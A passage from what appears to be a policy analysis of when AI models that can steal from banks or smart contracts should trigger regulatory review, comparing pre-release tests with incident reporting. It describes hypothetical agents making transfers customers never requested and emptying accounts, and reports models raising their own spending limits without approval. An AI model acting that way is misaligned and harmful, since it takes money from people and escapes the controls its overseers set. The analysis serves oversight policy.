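Model C doesn't trigger review under the draft, although it is very good at attacking smart contracts. At the mock bank, it fails all 20 runs because the fraud checks stop its payments. In a separate test, it empties 31 of 60 smart contracts that appeared after its training, at an average cost of $4 per contract.

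That result is defensible because smart contracts lack most of a bank's defences. But Model C could still steal a lot of cryptocurrency, and victims would have little chance of recovering it. Officials who want to cover that danger should write a separate threshold for smart contracts, because if they counted contracts as accounts, Model C would trigger a review of bank theft even though it had not stolen from a bank. Its skill with code might also put it above a general cyber threshold.

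Agent D has the login of a customer who asked it to review their spending. In 6 of 50 runs, it makes a transfer the customer never requested. This doesn't trigger review either, because the customer supplied the login, each transfer affects one account, and the agent doesn't have to defeat the bank's defences. The result measures the agent's tendency to overstep instructions more than its ability to steal.

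Agent D might nevertheless do more harm than Model C. If a million customers gave it similar tasks and it behaved as it did in the test, it would make about 120,000 unwanted transfers. Limits may not help much if the agent can change them. According to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten*, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets from Circle, a cryptocurrency company, without a person's approval.

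Barr's proposal for consent to each action would address Agent D better than a theft threshold would. If the bank asked the customer to approve every transfer on a separate device, the agent could still request the wrong payment but could not complete it alone. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler announced in September, would ask NIST to develop ways to find and control agents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the guidelines would cover verifying who built an agent and monitoring what it does.

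Model E succeeds against the defended bank in 3 of 20 runs. It empties 14, 11 and 23 accounts in those runs and takes about $144,000 in total. Model fees average $640 per run, or $12,800 for all 20. Nobody helps it after the first instruction. Model E therefore meets every condition and triggers review.

Changing one part of a case can change the verdict:

| Case | One change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
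| Model C | With the bank's defences off, it empties 12 accounts in each of four runs | Still no review, because the draft requires active defences |
| Agent D | From outside the bank, it uses a flaw to empty 12 other customers' accounts | Changes to review |
| Model E | A tester has to get it past one security check in every successful run | Changes to no review |
| Model E | Fees average $1,500 per run | Changes to no review |
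| Model E | The bank recovers enough money to leave no more than 8 accounts empty in any run | Changes to no review |
| Model E | It fails all 20 runs with safeguards on | Still review |

The Agent D row applies if testers also remove the login the agent had at the start, so that it has to get past the bank's defences to steal money.

Some of these changes would leave a dangerous model just below the threshold. If Model E cost $1,500 per run and prices then fell by half, the same theft would cost $750 and meet the condition. Developers should therefore have to report near misses, and testers should repeat the test when prices or tools change substantially. The last row shows why the capability test has to come first. Model E's safeguards may be good enough for a public release, but reviewers should look for ways around them before deciding.

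The review could end without a ban. De Mooy proposes a fixed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to collect more evidence, or restriction under a specific legal power. For Model E, reviewers might give banks several weeks' access before the public release to fix the weakness the model had used. If older models that anyone could download did equally well, reviewers might allow the release and concentrate on warning the banks.

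### Review after a test or after an incident

US officials have recently paid more attention to incidents than to tests of this kind. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that a central priority was how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond. MeriTalk reports that he cited Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and prevent it from happening again.

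An incident is stronger evidence than any simulation, because the thief has beaten real defences and taken real money. Incident reports can also reveal frauds that use old models, open-weight models or agents like D. With these reports, nobody has to build a mock bank or guess which methods criminals will choose.

A bank can see that money is missing but usually can't tell which model the thief used. A developer may see suspicious activity on its service but not whether any money moved. To connect the theft to a model, both would have to report to the same office. The Treasury would be a reasonable choice in the United States, since banks already send it reports of suspicious activity. New York's new AI office will be part of the state's banking regulator, which gives it a similar advantage.

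The delay can be expensive. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March, and criminals begin using it on 10 March to empty 200 accounts a day, with $3,000 in each. If officials need until 9 June to connect the thefts and begin a review, the criminals have had 91 days:

91 × 200 × $3,000 = $54.6 million

A test in January might have found the ability before anyone lost money, but it might also have missed the ability or delayed a model that no criminal would have used for theft.

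Companies may also choose what to disclose. Ten House members from both parties wrote in September that Congress "cannot rely on" risky tests and "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". A House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Officials could then learn about Model E's test results before a theft, even if those results didn't automatically trigger a review.

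Neither method will be compulsory at the federal level unless Congress passes new legislation or officials find the power in an existing statute. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will have a new opportunity to pass rules when they take control of Congress, but that doing so will be difficult.

A law could use both methods. A test result would start review before release, when officials can still give banks time to prepare. After release, a pattern of incidents, such as confirmed thefts from 50 accounts at two or more banks, all linked to the same model, would reopen the review, even if the model had passed the test. Officials would then need a way to limit a model already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which WLRN also describes, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain the ability to suspend them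 or cut off users.

Each method could also correct the other. If criminals robbed real banks with a model that had failed to rob the mock one, testers could study the thefts and add the weakness they had missed to the mock bank. If a model robbed the mock bank easily but a year of public use produced no known similar thefts, the mock bank's defences might be too weak. But criminals might have used the model to steal without anyone identifying it, so officials would need to check for that before strengthening those defences.
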